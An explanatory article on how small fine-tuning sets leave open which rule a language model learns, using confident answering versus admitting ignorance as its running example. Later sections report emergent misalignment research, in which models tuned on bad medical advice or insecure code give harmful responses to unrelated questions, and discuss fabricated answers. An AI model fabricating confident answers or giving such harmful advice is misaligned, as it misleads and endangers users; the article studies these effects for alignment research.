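# Which rule did the model learn? Fine-tuning on few examples, confident answers and admitted ignorance

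## What fine-tuning does, and the example used throughout

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a smaller set of examples to shape its behaviour. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into one that answers questions, keeps to a format, or replies "I don't know" when it hasn't learned the answer. The examples show the wanted behaviour on particular inputs, and the model's behaviour on other inputs depends on which general pattern it learned from the examples. A few hundred examples usually fit more than one pattern. This is called underdetermination. Factual question answering is a good place to study it, because a model that answers only when it has learned the answer and a model that answers everything behave identically until someone asks a question whose answer they haven't learned.

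### From pretraining to a tuned model

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training algorithms adjust these weights when the model makes mistakes, so that its performance improves (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the task is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a huge body of text. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 7.1 trillion tokens for its open model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion for the open model family of the same name from the Allen Institute for AI.

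Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned many facts but is not yet an assistant. If the prompt is only a question, the model may answer it or may continue with four more questions, because many documents contain lists of questions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with this. The developer collects prompts, each with a target response, and training shifts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to reproduce the targets. The loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce, and in SFT it measures how improbable the target is under the model's current weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual formula:

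$$\text{loss} = -\frac{\ln p_1 + \ln p_2 + \dots + \ln p_n}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the target response. The model, with its current weights, assigns probability *p*₁ to the first of those tokens, *p*₂ to the second, and so on, each given the prompt and the target's earlier tokens. The loss has no terms for the prompt's tokens.

In an example with invented numbers, the prompt is "Who founded Science of Mind?" and the target is "Ernest Holmes", with each word treated as one token. If the model assigns probability 0.5 to "Ernest" and then 0.9 to "Holmes", the loss is −(ln 0.5 + ln 0.9)/2, or about 0.40. If the prompt is instead "Where is Benedict located?" and the target is "Hubbard County", a model that doesn't know the answer might assign 0.01 to "Hubbard" and 0.8 to "County", for a loss of about 2.41. Training raises the probability of both targets, and pushes harder on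 the less probable one. The loss doesn't depend on whether the model already knew the fact or whether the target is true. If the target were "I don't know", training would make those words more probable in the same way. As Becker, Kemmler and colleagues point out in *Stick to What You Know* (2026), a factual example therefore shows the model how to answer and also trains it to make a claim that it may never have properly learned.

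Reinforcement learning (RL) uses no target response. The model writes responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics problems, Ettinger and colleagues used a checker that returns 1 when the answer matches a reference and 0 otherwise. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and training uses how far each response's score is above or below the group's average. If one of eight responses is right and seven are wrong, the average is 0.125, so the right response gets +0.875 and each wrong one gets −0.125. If one of the seven were "I don't know", it would also get −0.125. If all eight score 0, every difference is 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt, so Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups.

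So a scoring scheme of this kind gives a model no reason to prefer abstention, that is, declining to answer because it does not know or because the question has no available answer. Other schemes do, such as one for trivia questions in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2025), which gives +2 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 3 if it answers, so answering beats abstaining only when *p* is above 0.6. In the paper's alternative scheme, "I don't know" also scores −3, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right.

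Tuning sets are tiny compared with the pretraining text, though their sizes vary enormously. Liu and colleagues list about 2.9 million SFT examples, 150,000 pairs of responses for a further stage that trains the model to prefer the better response in each pair, and 29,800 RL prompts. The smaller of the Olmo 3 "thinking" models had about 2.27 million SFT examples and about 105,000 RL prompts. Very few examples may concern any single behaviour. Only 290 of the Olmo model's SFT examples, roughly one in 7,800, are about the model's own identity.

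Developers who adapt a model to one job use much less data. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used 5,000 examples from each of four customers' datasets for their standard runs, and Becker and colleagues used 3,468. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* cites a result in which 1,000 carefully chosen examples did as well as more than 50,000 noisy ones. Training a new behaviour on a few hundred examples is also ordinary practice. Google Cloud's *Prepare supervised fine-tuning data for Gemini models* recommends that customers start with 100. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide to a service that no longer takes new users, sets the minimum at 10 and mentions improvements with 50 to 100.

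### What it means for a model to know a fact

A model "knows" the capital of a district in Belize if it reliably gives the right answer when asked in a suitable way. Researchers estimate this by asking the base model the question many times and counting the correct answers. A base model may not treat a bare question as a request, so they put a few other questions with their answers before it, which makes an answer the natural continuation.

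Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, spell the procedure out. For each question they draw ten random sets of four solved questions of the same form, so that "Where is Paris located?" follows other questions about where places are. With each set they record one "greedy" answer, for which the model takes the most probable token at every step, and 16 further answers with some randomness in the choice of tokens. That makes 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question. They then sort the questions into four grades:

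| Grade | Correct answers from the base model | Example (correct answer) | Some of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All greedy answers | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | Ernest Holmes |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | Belmopan, Punta Gorda |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer, at least one sampled answer | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | Actor, film director, journalist, musician |
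| Unknown | None | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington, Texas |

For the base model in question, Google's PaLM 2-S, 36% of the questions came out as Unknown.

The threshold for WeaklyKnown is low. A model that guesses the right answer by luck one time in fifty has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁶⁰) of doing so at least once in 160 independent tries. Journalism is a common occupation among people who get written about, so a model could reach "journalist" fairly soon by guessing likely occupations. Gekhman and colleagues take even an occasional correct answer as a sign that the model has some association with the fact, which seems doubtful for questions with few plausible answers. The estimate can also understate what the model knows. The United States has more than one Benedict, and a model that correctly locates a different one gets no credit. A correct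 answer in unexpected wording also gets no credit if the scoring requires an exact match.

Other researchers separate what a model knows from what it doesn't in different ways. Kang and colleagues sample 12 answers to each trivia question and call the question unfamiliar if the number of wrong answers exceeds a threshold. Becker and colleagues assess single claims inside longer responses. A second model writes five questions about each claim, to guard against any one question giving away its own answer, and the base model answers each question twice. The claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one.

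A question is known, roughly, if the base model can answer it reliably, and unknown if it can't. Many questions fall in between, and none of these cut-offs marks a natural boundary. The label also depends on the model, so a question that is unknown to a small model may be known to a larger one.

We can now define fabrication fairly precisely as a specific, confident and false answer where the model lacks the knowledge. Hallucination is the more common word, but people often use it more broadly. Becker and colleagues, for instance, use "factuality hallucination" for generated claims that contradict real-world facts, which would include a mistake about something the model usually gets right.

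### A question-answering model that should admit ignorance

Suppose a developer wants a model that answers factual questions and admits when it lacks the answer. She samples the base model's answers and keeps 300 questions it can already answer correctly. She then writes a short, confident, correct answer to each, such as "Ernest Holmes" for "Who founded Science of Mind?", and fine-tunes the base model on these pairs. None of the 300 questions happens to be about the future.

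Every one of these examples is a fair specimen of what she wants. But the set fits at least three candidate rules, meaning general patterns of behaviour that agree with all the training examples and also settle what to do with new questions:

- The answer-always rule: give a confident, specific answer to every question, whether or not the model knows it.
- The answer-if-known rule: answer when the model knows the answer, and otherwise say "I don't know".
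- The surface-cue rule: say "I don't know" when the question looks a certain way, whatever the model knows. Let the cue here be that the question asks about the future.

Four questions show where the rules agree and differ. We assume the base model has the grades in the table above and has also learned when Halley's Comet is due back.

| Question | Answer-always | Answer-if-known | Surface-cue |
|---|---|---|---|
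| Who founded Science of Mind? | Ernest Holmes | Ernest Holmes | Ernest Holmes |
| Where is Benedict located? | A fabrication, such as "Louisiana" | I don't know | A fabrication, such as "Louisiana" |
| In what year will Halley's Comet next return? | 2061 | 2061 | I don't know |
| Which country will win the men's football World Cup in 2090? | The name of some country | I don't know | I don't know |

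The developer's training set consists entirely of questions like the one about Science of Mind, on which all three columns match. She could detect a model that fabricates by asking the question about Benedict, and one that merely reacts to the future tense by asking the one about the comet. If she tested her model only on questions like the one about the World Cup, she would see a sensible "I don't know" every time and could easily be misled into concluding that the model abstains because it lacks the answer.

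The answer-if-known rule, which is the one she wants, fits the examples only because she screened out questions the model couldn't answer. Confident answers to those questions would have shown the model answering beyond its knowledge. The surface-cue rule becomes a serious candidate if she adds examples of abstention that happen to resemble one another, though it may seem far-fetched while the training set never contains the words "I don't know".

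The difference between the two rules matters a great deal to the user, but a simple accuracy score doesn't show it. Take 100 questions, of which the base model knows 64, the share that Gekhman and colleagues found when they counted all three known grades. Suppose, generously, that the tuned model gets those 64 right and that no guess on the rest succeeds. A model that learned the answer-always rule gives 64 correct answers and 36 fabrications, all in the same assured tone. A model that learned the answer-if-known rule gives the same 64 correct answers and admits ignorance on the other 36. Both score 64%, but the first model's user can't tell which answers are false.

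People usually ask a factual question because they don't know the answer, so they can seldom spot a wrong one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists fabricated information among the failures of current systems and describes early evidence of "automation bias", a tendency to trust an AI system's output without enough scrutiny. A model that follows the surface-cue rule may be the most misleading to these users. It withholds some answers that it has, and its occasional "I don't know" makes its other answers look as if they had been checked.

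When a model abstains, the user loses a guess that might have been useful. Someone at a pub quiz with no penalty for wrong answers would rather have the guess, and someone looking for leads to follow up might too. Even they are better off if the guess is labeled as a guess.

"Rule" here means a regularity in behaviour. A model follows the answer-if-known rule if its answers and abstentions match what the base model could and could not answer. This does not assume that the weights contain a statement of the rule, or that part of the network checks a list of known facts before the model replies. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and a rule describes the resulting behaviour. Two models could fit the same rule through very different internal mechanisms. A single model could also abstain correctly on geography but fabricate answers about people's lives, so we have to test whether any one rule describes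 it.

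## When the examples leave the rule open

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman described the developer's problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He asked why seeing many green emeralds should lead us to expect the next one to be green, and he invented the word "grue" as a rival to "green". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman* defines a thing as grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future time *t*, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before *t*. Before *t*, every examined emerald is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But an emerald first examined after *t* should be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

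The definition of "grue" mentions a time only because we start from "green" and "blue", which was Goodman's reply to the objection that the word is a cheat. If "bleen" means blue if examined before *t* and otherwise green, then someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a time to define "green" (grue if examined before *t*, otherwise bleen). So neither the evidence nor the form of the words determines which generalization is sensible. Goodman's own answer was to prefer the better "entrenched" word, which here is "green", because people have applied it to new cases far more often than "grue".

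Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, restate the riddle for a neural network. The network learns to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs, and in every training photo the top-left pixel happens to be red. It may have learned to recognize the animal, or it may have learned to name the right animal when the pixel is red and the wrong one when the pixel is yellow. Nobody seriously expects it to learn the pixel rule, even though both rules fit every training photo and a network can represent them about equally easily.

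Aaronson and colleagues choose between such rules by sparsity, preferring those that depend on few features. "Green" depends only on the kind of stone, while "grue" depends on the stone and the time. They prove that, with enough training examples, a sparse rule that fits them will also do well on new data, provided that the features used by the learned rule and the correct rule have the same distribution as in training, even if all other features change arbitrarily.

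Sparsity seems to favor the rule our developer doesn't want. The answer-always rule needs no information about the question to decide whether to answer. The answer-if-known rule, which she hopes the model will learn, needs one feature, whether the model knows the answer. Like the red pixel, that feature never varies in her examples, the 300 screened questions, so the answer-if-known rule looks more like "grue" than the answer-always rule does.

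Her hope isn't absurd, because simplicity depends on the features a learner has available, and a network's features may differ from ours. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that we find green things alike because recognizing them was useful to our ancestors, and notes that deep networks also detect features that humans can't understand. A pretrained model may well have acquired something like Goodman's entrenchment from the human writing in its training data. The developer also has an advantage over the gemologist, because she can ask her model about Benedict now, while nobody can examine a post-*t* emerald before *t*.

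### What counts as underdetermination

Take a training set with inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and target responses *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. The set underdetermines the choice between two rules *f* and *g* if

$$f(x_i) = g(x_i) = y_i \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \text{but} \qquad f(x^*) \neq g(x^*) \ \text{ for some input } x^*.$$

The input *x*\* is a discriminating example. "Where is Benedict located?" is one for the answer-always and answer-if-known rules. Ten thousand more known questions would not help distinguish these rules, because both give the same response to all of them.

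Taken literally, the definition covers every training set that leaves out some possible input, because we can always write a rule that matches the examples and does something bizarre elsewhere. The definition is useful only when limited to rules a model might actually learn and inputs people might actually send.

Underdetermination is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones of the same kind. A model that had memorized its 300 answers, and replied "Ernest Holmes" when asked about other founders, would have overfitted. A held-out test, which uses questions drawn in the same way but kept out of training, would reveal this. But if the held-out questions went through the same screening, the test couldn't distinguish answer-always from answer-if-known, because a model following either rule would get full marks.

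Label noise means some of the targets are wrong. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, point to a likely case in MNLI, a dataset for training models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence states that 58 percent of a hospital company's beds lie empty. The second repeats this and adds "said the report". The label is "entailment", although the first sentence mentions no report. Correcting the label would solve that problem, but none of the developer's 300 answers is wrong.

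Distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in training and the inputs in use, often reveals that the training data left the choice of rule open. It can also cause errors when the data settled that choice. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) discusses a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink around lesions that doctors had already judged cancerous. The ink helped predict the diagnosis, so the most accurate predictor on those images had to use it. Any model trained well on those images should therefore make much the same errors when the ink is absent.

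When the data leave the choice open, by contrast, a good rule fits them as well as a bad one, and two models trained the same way can learn different rules. D'Amour and colleagues test for this by retraining a model several times, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. If the copies agree on the ordinary test but differ on a specially designed one, the training left something open. They call this condition underspecification. Their definition is slightly narrower than the one above because it also requires the competing models to do equally well on held-out data from the same source.

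### The Bayesian calculation

Bayes' rule gives a way to count how much a set of examples favours one rule over another. Write *A* for answer-always, *K* for answer-if-known and *D* for the training data. Then

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(K \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(K)} \times \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid K)}$$

The posterior odds on the left equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior odds compare how plausible the rules were before the data, and the likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the data are under *A* as under *K*.

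Suppose we start with made-up probabilities of 60% for answer-always, 30% for answer-if-known and 10% for the surface-cue rule, which in this example is "say 'I don't know' to questions about the future". We score only whether each response is an answer or an abstention. To allow for slips, we assume that the kind of response a rule prescribes has probability 0.99 and the other kind has probability 0.01.

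Now suppose the examples are 100 known questions with confident answers, none about the future. All three rules call for an answer every time, so the data have probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 0.37, under each. The likelihood ratio between any two rules is therefore 1, and the odds of answer-always to answer-if-known stay at 2 to 1.

The next three examples are unknown questions like the one about the 2090 World Cup, each with the response "I don't know". Each response has probability 0.99 under answer-if-known and 0.01 under answer-always, so together they multiply the odds in favor of answer-if-known by 99³, or 970,299. Answer-if-known goes from half as plausible as answer-always to about 485,000 times as plausible. But the surface-cue rule also gives "I don't know" for all three, so its plausibility relative to answer-if-known doesn't change. The last example is the question about Benedict,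 again with "I don't know".

| Data so far | Answer-always | Answer-if-known | Surface-cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 100 known questions, answered | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Plus 3 unknown questions about the future, "I don't know" | under 0.001% | 75% | 25% |
| Plus the question about Benedict, "I don't know" | under 0.001% | 99.7% | 0.3% |

The exact figures depend on the slip rate. At 10%, each of these abstentions would multiply the odds against answer-always by 9, and three would still multiply them by 729. A single confident answer to an unknown question would divide those odds by 9.

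The last row also makes the data look more conclusive than they are, because we began with only one surface cue. The rule "Say 'I don't know' to questions about the future and about small American places" fits all 104 examples too, if no known question was about a small American place. An example that rules out one cue can fail to rule out a slightly more complicated one. At some point we have to rely on the prior and dismiss the remaining cues as too contrived.

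Gradient descent, the usual training method, keeps one set of weights and changes it step by step in the direction that lowers the loss. A Bayesian learner instead assigns a probability to each of the three rules, and the 100 known questions don't change those probabilities. Each of those questions does change the weights, so the model may become much more likely to make something up about Benedict, even though the examples gave no reason to favour that rule. Going over the same examples three times changes the weights further, whereas a Bayesian learner gains nothing from seeing the same evidence again.

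Two models that assign the same probability to every training target have the same loss, even if they behave differently on other inputs. If training reliably produces one rather than the other, the cause must be something other than fit, such as the base model's weights or the details of the training procedure.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, likewise call inductive biases "akin to a prior distribution over models", because training reaches some equally good models more often than others. They also mention findings that a common form of gradient descent approximates Bayesian inference fairly well when the prior for each function is how often a randomly initialized network computes it. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, though, so its prior would have to reflect the pretrained model. Nobody has measured that prior, and our 60, 30 and 10 percent are placeholders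 for it.

### Equal scores and different rules

This ambiguity matters in practice because training doesn't always settle on the same rule. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, on MNLI. The copies began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top. On the ordinary test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies agreed on an average of 93.1% of the labels.

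They then tested the copies on HANS, which is designed to detect crude strategies. A model can do well on MNLI by analyzing sentence structure, but it can also do fairly well by assuming that a sentence follows from another whenever the other contains all its words. The two strategies give different answers for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, while random guessing would give 50%. Most copies had evidently learned something close to the word-overlap rule, and even the best was far from mastering a distinction that people find easy.

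This case doesn't fit the definition exactly, because the ordinary test includes a few pairs that contradict the overlap rule, and the training set presumably does too. Still, the strategies fit the examples almost equally well. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the loss has many local minima, settings of the weights that no small change improves, and that which one a run reaches is more or less arbitrary. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding consistent with this: copies that do relatively well on the overlap cases and copies that fail lie in separate "basins", low-loss regions of weight settings with higher loss between them.

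D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in other tasks. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, but on heavily pixelated versions of the images the standard deviation was 2.4 points. They also used BERT to build 100 models that score how similar two sentences are. The models' scores all correlated with human scores at 0.87 to 0.90. But the correlation between the models' gender associations for professions and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

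D'Amour and colleagues also tried a larger image classifier with far more pretraining. It settled on the same rule more consistently in some tests and less consistently in others. The standard deviation fell to 0.8 points on pixelated images, but on images with altered contrast it was 1.9 points, against 0.8 for the smaller classifier. The models all date from 2020 or earlier, so the sizes of the gaps are weak evidence about a current assistant.

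Their simplest illustration is a standard epidemic model rather than a neural network. In this model, infections at first grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the transmission rate and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. With invented values, β = 0.5 and *D* = 5 give a growth rate of 0.3 per day, and so do β = 0.4 and *D* = 10. The early case counts look practically the same, yet at the peak about 23% of the population is infected in the first epidemic and about 40% in the second. A study of how long patients stay infectious would help a forecaster choose between them, but more precise counts from the first weeks would barely help.

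In language tasks we can seldom write down every competing rule. An experiment with very small networks avoided this problem by using two groups from mathematics. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third, as addition does for the hours on a clock. The researchers chose two operations on the same 120 elements that give the same result for 55% of all pairs. They trained 100 networks on exactly the pairs where the operations agree, varying only the initial weights. About four of the networks learned to compute one operation correctly on every pair, and about six learned the other. The remaining 90 or so got the training pairs right but followed neither operation on the other pairs.

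When the researchers in this experiment trained networks on only 60% of the overlapping pairs, the networks still got the whole overlap right, including the pairs they had not seen. A developer who tested them on held-out pairs from the overlap would therefore have seen perfect scores, but could not have told which operation, if either, a network would compute outside it. In a larger run, with 10,000 networks and two operations on 24 elements, 6.5% learned one operation and 0.5% the other, so networks can learn one operation more often even when the data fit both equally well. These networks had a single hidden layer and no pretraining, so I wouldn't apply the percentages to language models. But the large majority followed neither operation, which suggests that any short list of candidate rules, including our list of three, may omit the rule a model learned.

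Reizinger and colleagues extend the argument to pretraining. They trained a small language model on strings made of some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s. In every string, the counts match and no *a* comes after a *b*. A prompt like "abaa" already breaks the ordering rule, but the model can still make the counts match by adding two *b*s. Such prompts never occur in the training data, so whether the model does this has no effect on the loss. On prompts of this kind, the model made the counts match 43.7% of the time. Two other versions, one given extra training on helpful examples and the other on misleading ones, reached the same test loss but behaved very differently on these prompts.

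Even unlimited text from the same source would not single out one model, which is called non-identifiability. In real text, few prompts are strictly impossible. For prompts that are very rare, Reizinger and colleagues prove a related result in a simplified setting. If a model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, other models can match its text probabilities as closely as we like and still lack that ability.

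Two models that assign the same probabilities to text can still respond differently to fine-tuning, because networks with different weights can give identical outputs and fine-tuning acts on the weights. Reizinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which models with the same pretraining loss differed by 10% in accuracy after fine-tuning. A developer who switches to another base model that predicts text equally well therefore can't assume that her 300 questions will teach it the same rule.

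### Does fine-tuning only select what is already there?

LIMA, a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues, raises a serious objection to worrying about small tuning sets. It proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people (quoted in Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, 2026). Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on only 1,000 curated examples. Human judges rated its responses as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, according to an expert's answer in *OpenScholar* (2024). On this hypothesis, the base model can already admit ignorance, and 300 examples only have to bring that ability out.

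Later tests support part of this. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned several open models on growing numbers of examples. Style and format had nearly stopped improving by 100 examples. Accuracy on mathematics and multi-step questions kept rising with more data, mostly because the models made fewer reasoning errors.

A model trained on the 1,000 general examples in the LIMA set solved 14.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, while a model trained on 1,000 mathematics problems solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's 84.4% of the time, so anyone who relied on its preferences would have picked the model that solved fewer of the mathematics problems.

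*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports a similar division. It adapts only the last layer of a base model, which turns internal activity into token probabilities. This was enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but a gap remained on mathematics and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model's answers are true. The TruthfulQA gap, if real, matters here because fabrication is a failure of truthfulness. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that there is no good reason to limit "superficial" to what changing the last layer can bring out.

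They propose a different measure, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score when it has access to the base model. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or extra weights, in compressed form. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, was enough to bring the larger Olmo 3 base model to 72.2% on GSM8K. None of the base models they tested had scored above 29.6% unaided. They can't prove that no shorter program exists, but a shorter one would only strengthen their case. Their answer to the critics who found that accuracy keeps rising with more data is that very high scores may take more information than good ones.

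I find this fairly convincing as an account of how little information adaptation can require, but a small set of examples may still not supply the right information. Pretraining text contains quizzes in which every question gets an answer, interviews in which people admit they don't know, and forum threads in which people bluff. A base model can imitate all of these, so fine-tuning still has to select one behaviour from several. Choosing between two equally plausible rules takes one bit. In the calculation above, the question about Benedict provides log₂ 99, or about 6.6 bits, of evidence against answer-always, while the 100 known questions provide none.

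An experiment with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, shows such a choice. The model can already judge whether a tweet is positive or negative when asked. The experimenter fine-tuned it on 256 tweets with the vague instruction "Evaluate the following text", using a different pair of labels in each of four runs. All four versions learned the task and could also do it in French. The experimenter then asked each version for the opposite of its evaluation. Only the versions with sensible labels ("Positive" and "Negative", or 1 and 0) ever reversed their answers. The versions trained with 0 for positive and 1 for negative, or with "Horizontal" and "Vertical", never did. No tweet in the training set had a reversed instruction, so the examples fitted both the rule "label the sentiment" and the rule "follow the instruction, where 'evaluate' means 'label the sentiment'".

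## What makes a model settle on one rule

Inductive bias is whatever makes training favor one rule when several fit the examples equally well. In the Bayesian calculation above, we represented this bias with prior odds that we made up. Experiments on language models have begun to show what the real odds depend on.

A model may settle on one rule over another because that rule needs a smaller change to the weights. Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights and takes a limited number of small steps, so it should find nearby solutions more easily than distant ones. Researchers measure the size of a change by its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual weights. They compare how low two solutions can bring the training loss at the same norm.

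A solution can also have the advantage of being robust to small changes in the weights. Each training step uses only a few examples, which makes its changes to the weights somewhat random, so a solution that stops working after a slight disturbance is hard to reach and keep. Researchers measure robustness by adding random noise to the learned change and recording how fast the training loss rises.

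Pretraining may also have made a rule familiar. If the base model can already imitate a Victorian, fine-tuning only has to make that imitation more likely. Familiarity is harder to measure. Researchers have compared the model's internal activity on the training examples with its activity on new prompts, measured how much a learned change affects predictions on ordinary text, and altered the data the model is trained on before fine-tuning.

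### Bad medical advice and general misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the best-studied case of a model settling on an unexpected rule. A model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow area starts giving harmful responses on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers discovered this by accident in models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code. Such a model might give harmful advice to a user who says she has had enough of her husband, even though its fine-tuning examples were all about programming.

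*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) examines why this happens. The researchers fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, which fit both "give harmful advice" and "give harmful advice on medical questions". The tuned model gave misaligned responses to about 40% of general questions, although a person would probably expect it to learn the medical rule. Experts apparently expected that too, since they failed to predict emergent misalignment in a survey registered in advance.

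Adding good advice on other subjects was a poor remedy. The model still became generally misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. General misalignment disappeared only at a dilution of 1 to 12, and at that ratio the model hardly learned to give bad medical advice either.

A penalty on changes outside medicine did produce the narrow rule. For each example of medical advice, another model wrote a parallel one in a different field, such as finance. Training then minimized

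$$\text{loss on bad medical advice} + \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}$$

where *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and the tuned model on the non-medical examples. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to every next token, and it grows as they move apart. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. In the terms used earlier, the penalty supplies discriminating examples, because the narrow and general rules disagree about finance.

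| Training data and method | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned responses to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
| Diluted 1 to 12 with good advice | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with the KL penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

The model can therefore represent the narrow rule, but ordinary training doesn't arrive at it. To find out why, Soligo and colleagues compared narrow and general solutions in three forms. The smallest was a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activity at one layer. The other two used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) at ranks 1 and 32. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices, whose rank limits how complicated the change can be.

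They scaled each solution up and down and recorded its loss on the medical training data at each norm. The general solution usually needed a smaller norm to do its best, and its best loss was lower. For robustness, they replaced each learned set of numbers *x* with

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y$$

where *y* is noise at right angles to *x* and ε sets its share. At every noise level and in every form, the narrow solution's loss rose more. They also took models that had learned the narrow rule, removed the penalty and went on training. Both the steering vectors and the LoRA versions drifted back to general misalignment.

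Some models trained with a weak penalty showed no general misalignment until the researchers scaled up the learned change. These models had learned the general rule, but too weakly for it to show in their answers.

The general solution has the lower loss even on medical questions, which is surprising because both rules call for the same bad advice there. One proposed explanation is that the narrow solution needs a gate, an internal test of whether a question is medical, and the gate sometimes fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each answer is one token and the general solution always gives the target probability 0.7, for a loss of −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. The narrow solution gives it 0.8 on 95% of the questions, but 0.01 on the 5% where the gate fails. Its average probability is higher, at 0.76, but its loss is also higher, at 0.95 × 0.22 + 0.05 × 4.61, or about 0.44, because the large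 losses on the few failures outweigh the small gains on the other questions.

Language models are very good at recognizing medical questions, which counts against this explanation. A gate could also tend to treat doubtful cases as medical without making the model praise dictators in answer to clearly unrelated questions. Perhaps the gate is unreliable only early in training, while it is still forming, and the general solution gets ahead during that time. The measurements show that the general solution performs better, but not why.

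They also don't show which advantage matters, because the general solution had all of them. It took a smaller change, withstood more noise and was, according to the paper's abstract, "more influential in the pre-training distribution". Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for an alternative solution by varying how the learning rate rose and fell while a model trained on risky financial advice. They found no run that had a similar or lower training loss and was meaningfully less misaligned elsewhere. This is consistent with a strong pull toward the general solution, but they tested only one model and one dataset.

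In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) partly test the idea that size decides which rule a model settles on. They trained five models on unsafe advice in one field and compared the rate of unsafe responses there with the rate in other fields. After a standard transformation of the rates, the results for different models and settings fell close to one line for each pair of fields. A steeper line means the behaviour spreads more as the model learns it.

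If the model learned the general rule because that took a smaller change to its weights, discouraging large changes should affect the slope. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, varying the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, changed the slope by at most 0.13, and the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning was no bigger. But training only the last three layers lowered the slope by a median of 0.28, so the location of the change seems to matter more than these limits on its size. Neither weight decay nor LoRA directly fixes the norm of the change, so these results weaken the size explanation without refuting it.

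### How general is "general"?

These models tend to give more evil responses to prompts that are closer to their harmful training examples, so "give harmful advice everywhere" is a poor description of what they learn. Li and colleagues took 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations that could plausibly receive an evil answer. For each prompt, they measured how far the original model's internal activity was from its average activity on the harmful training examples. They then fine-tuned the model and had another model score how evil its responses were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and evil score averaged −0.73.

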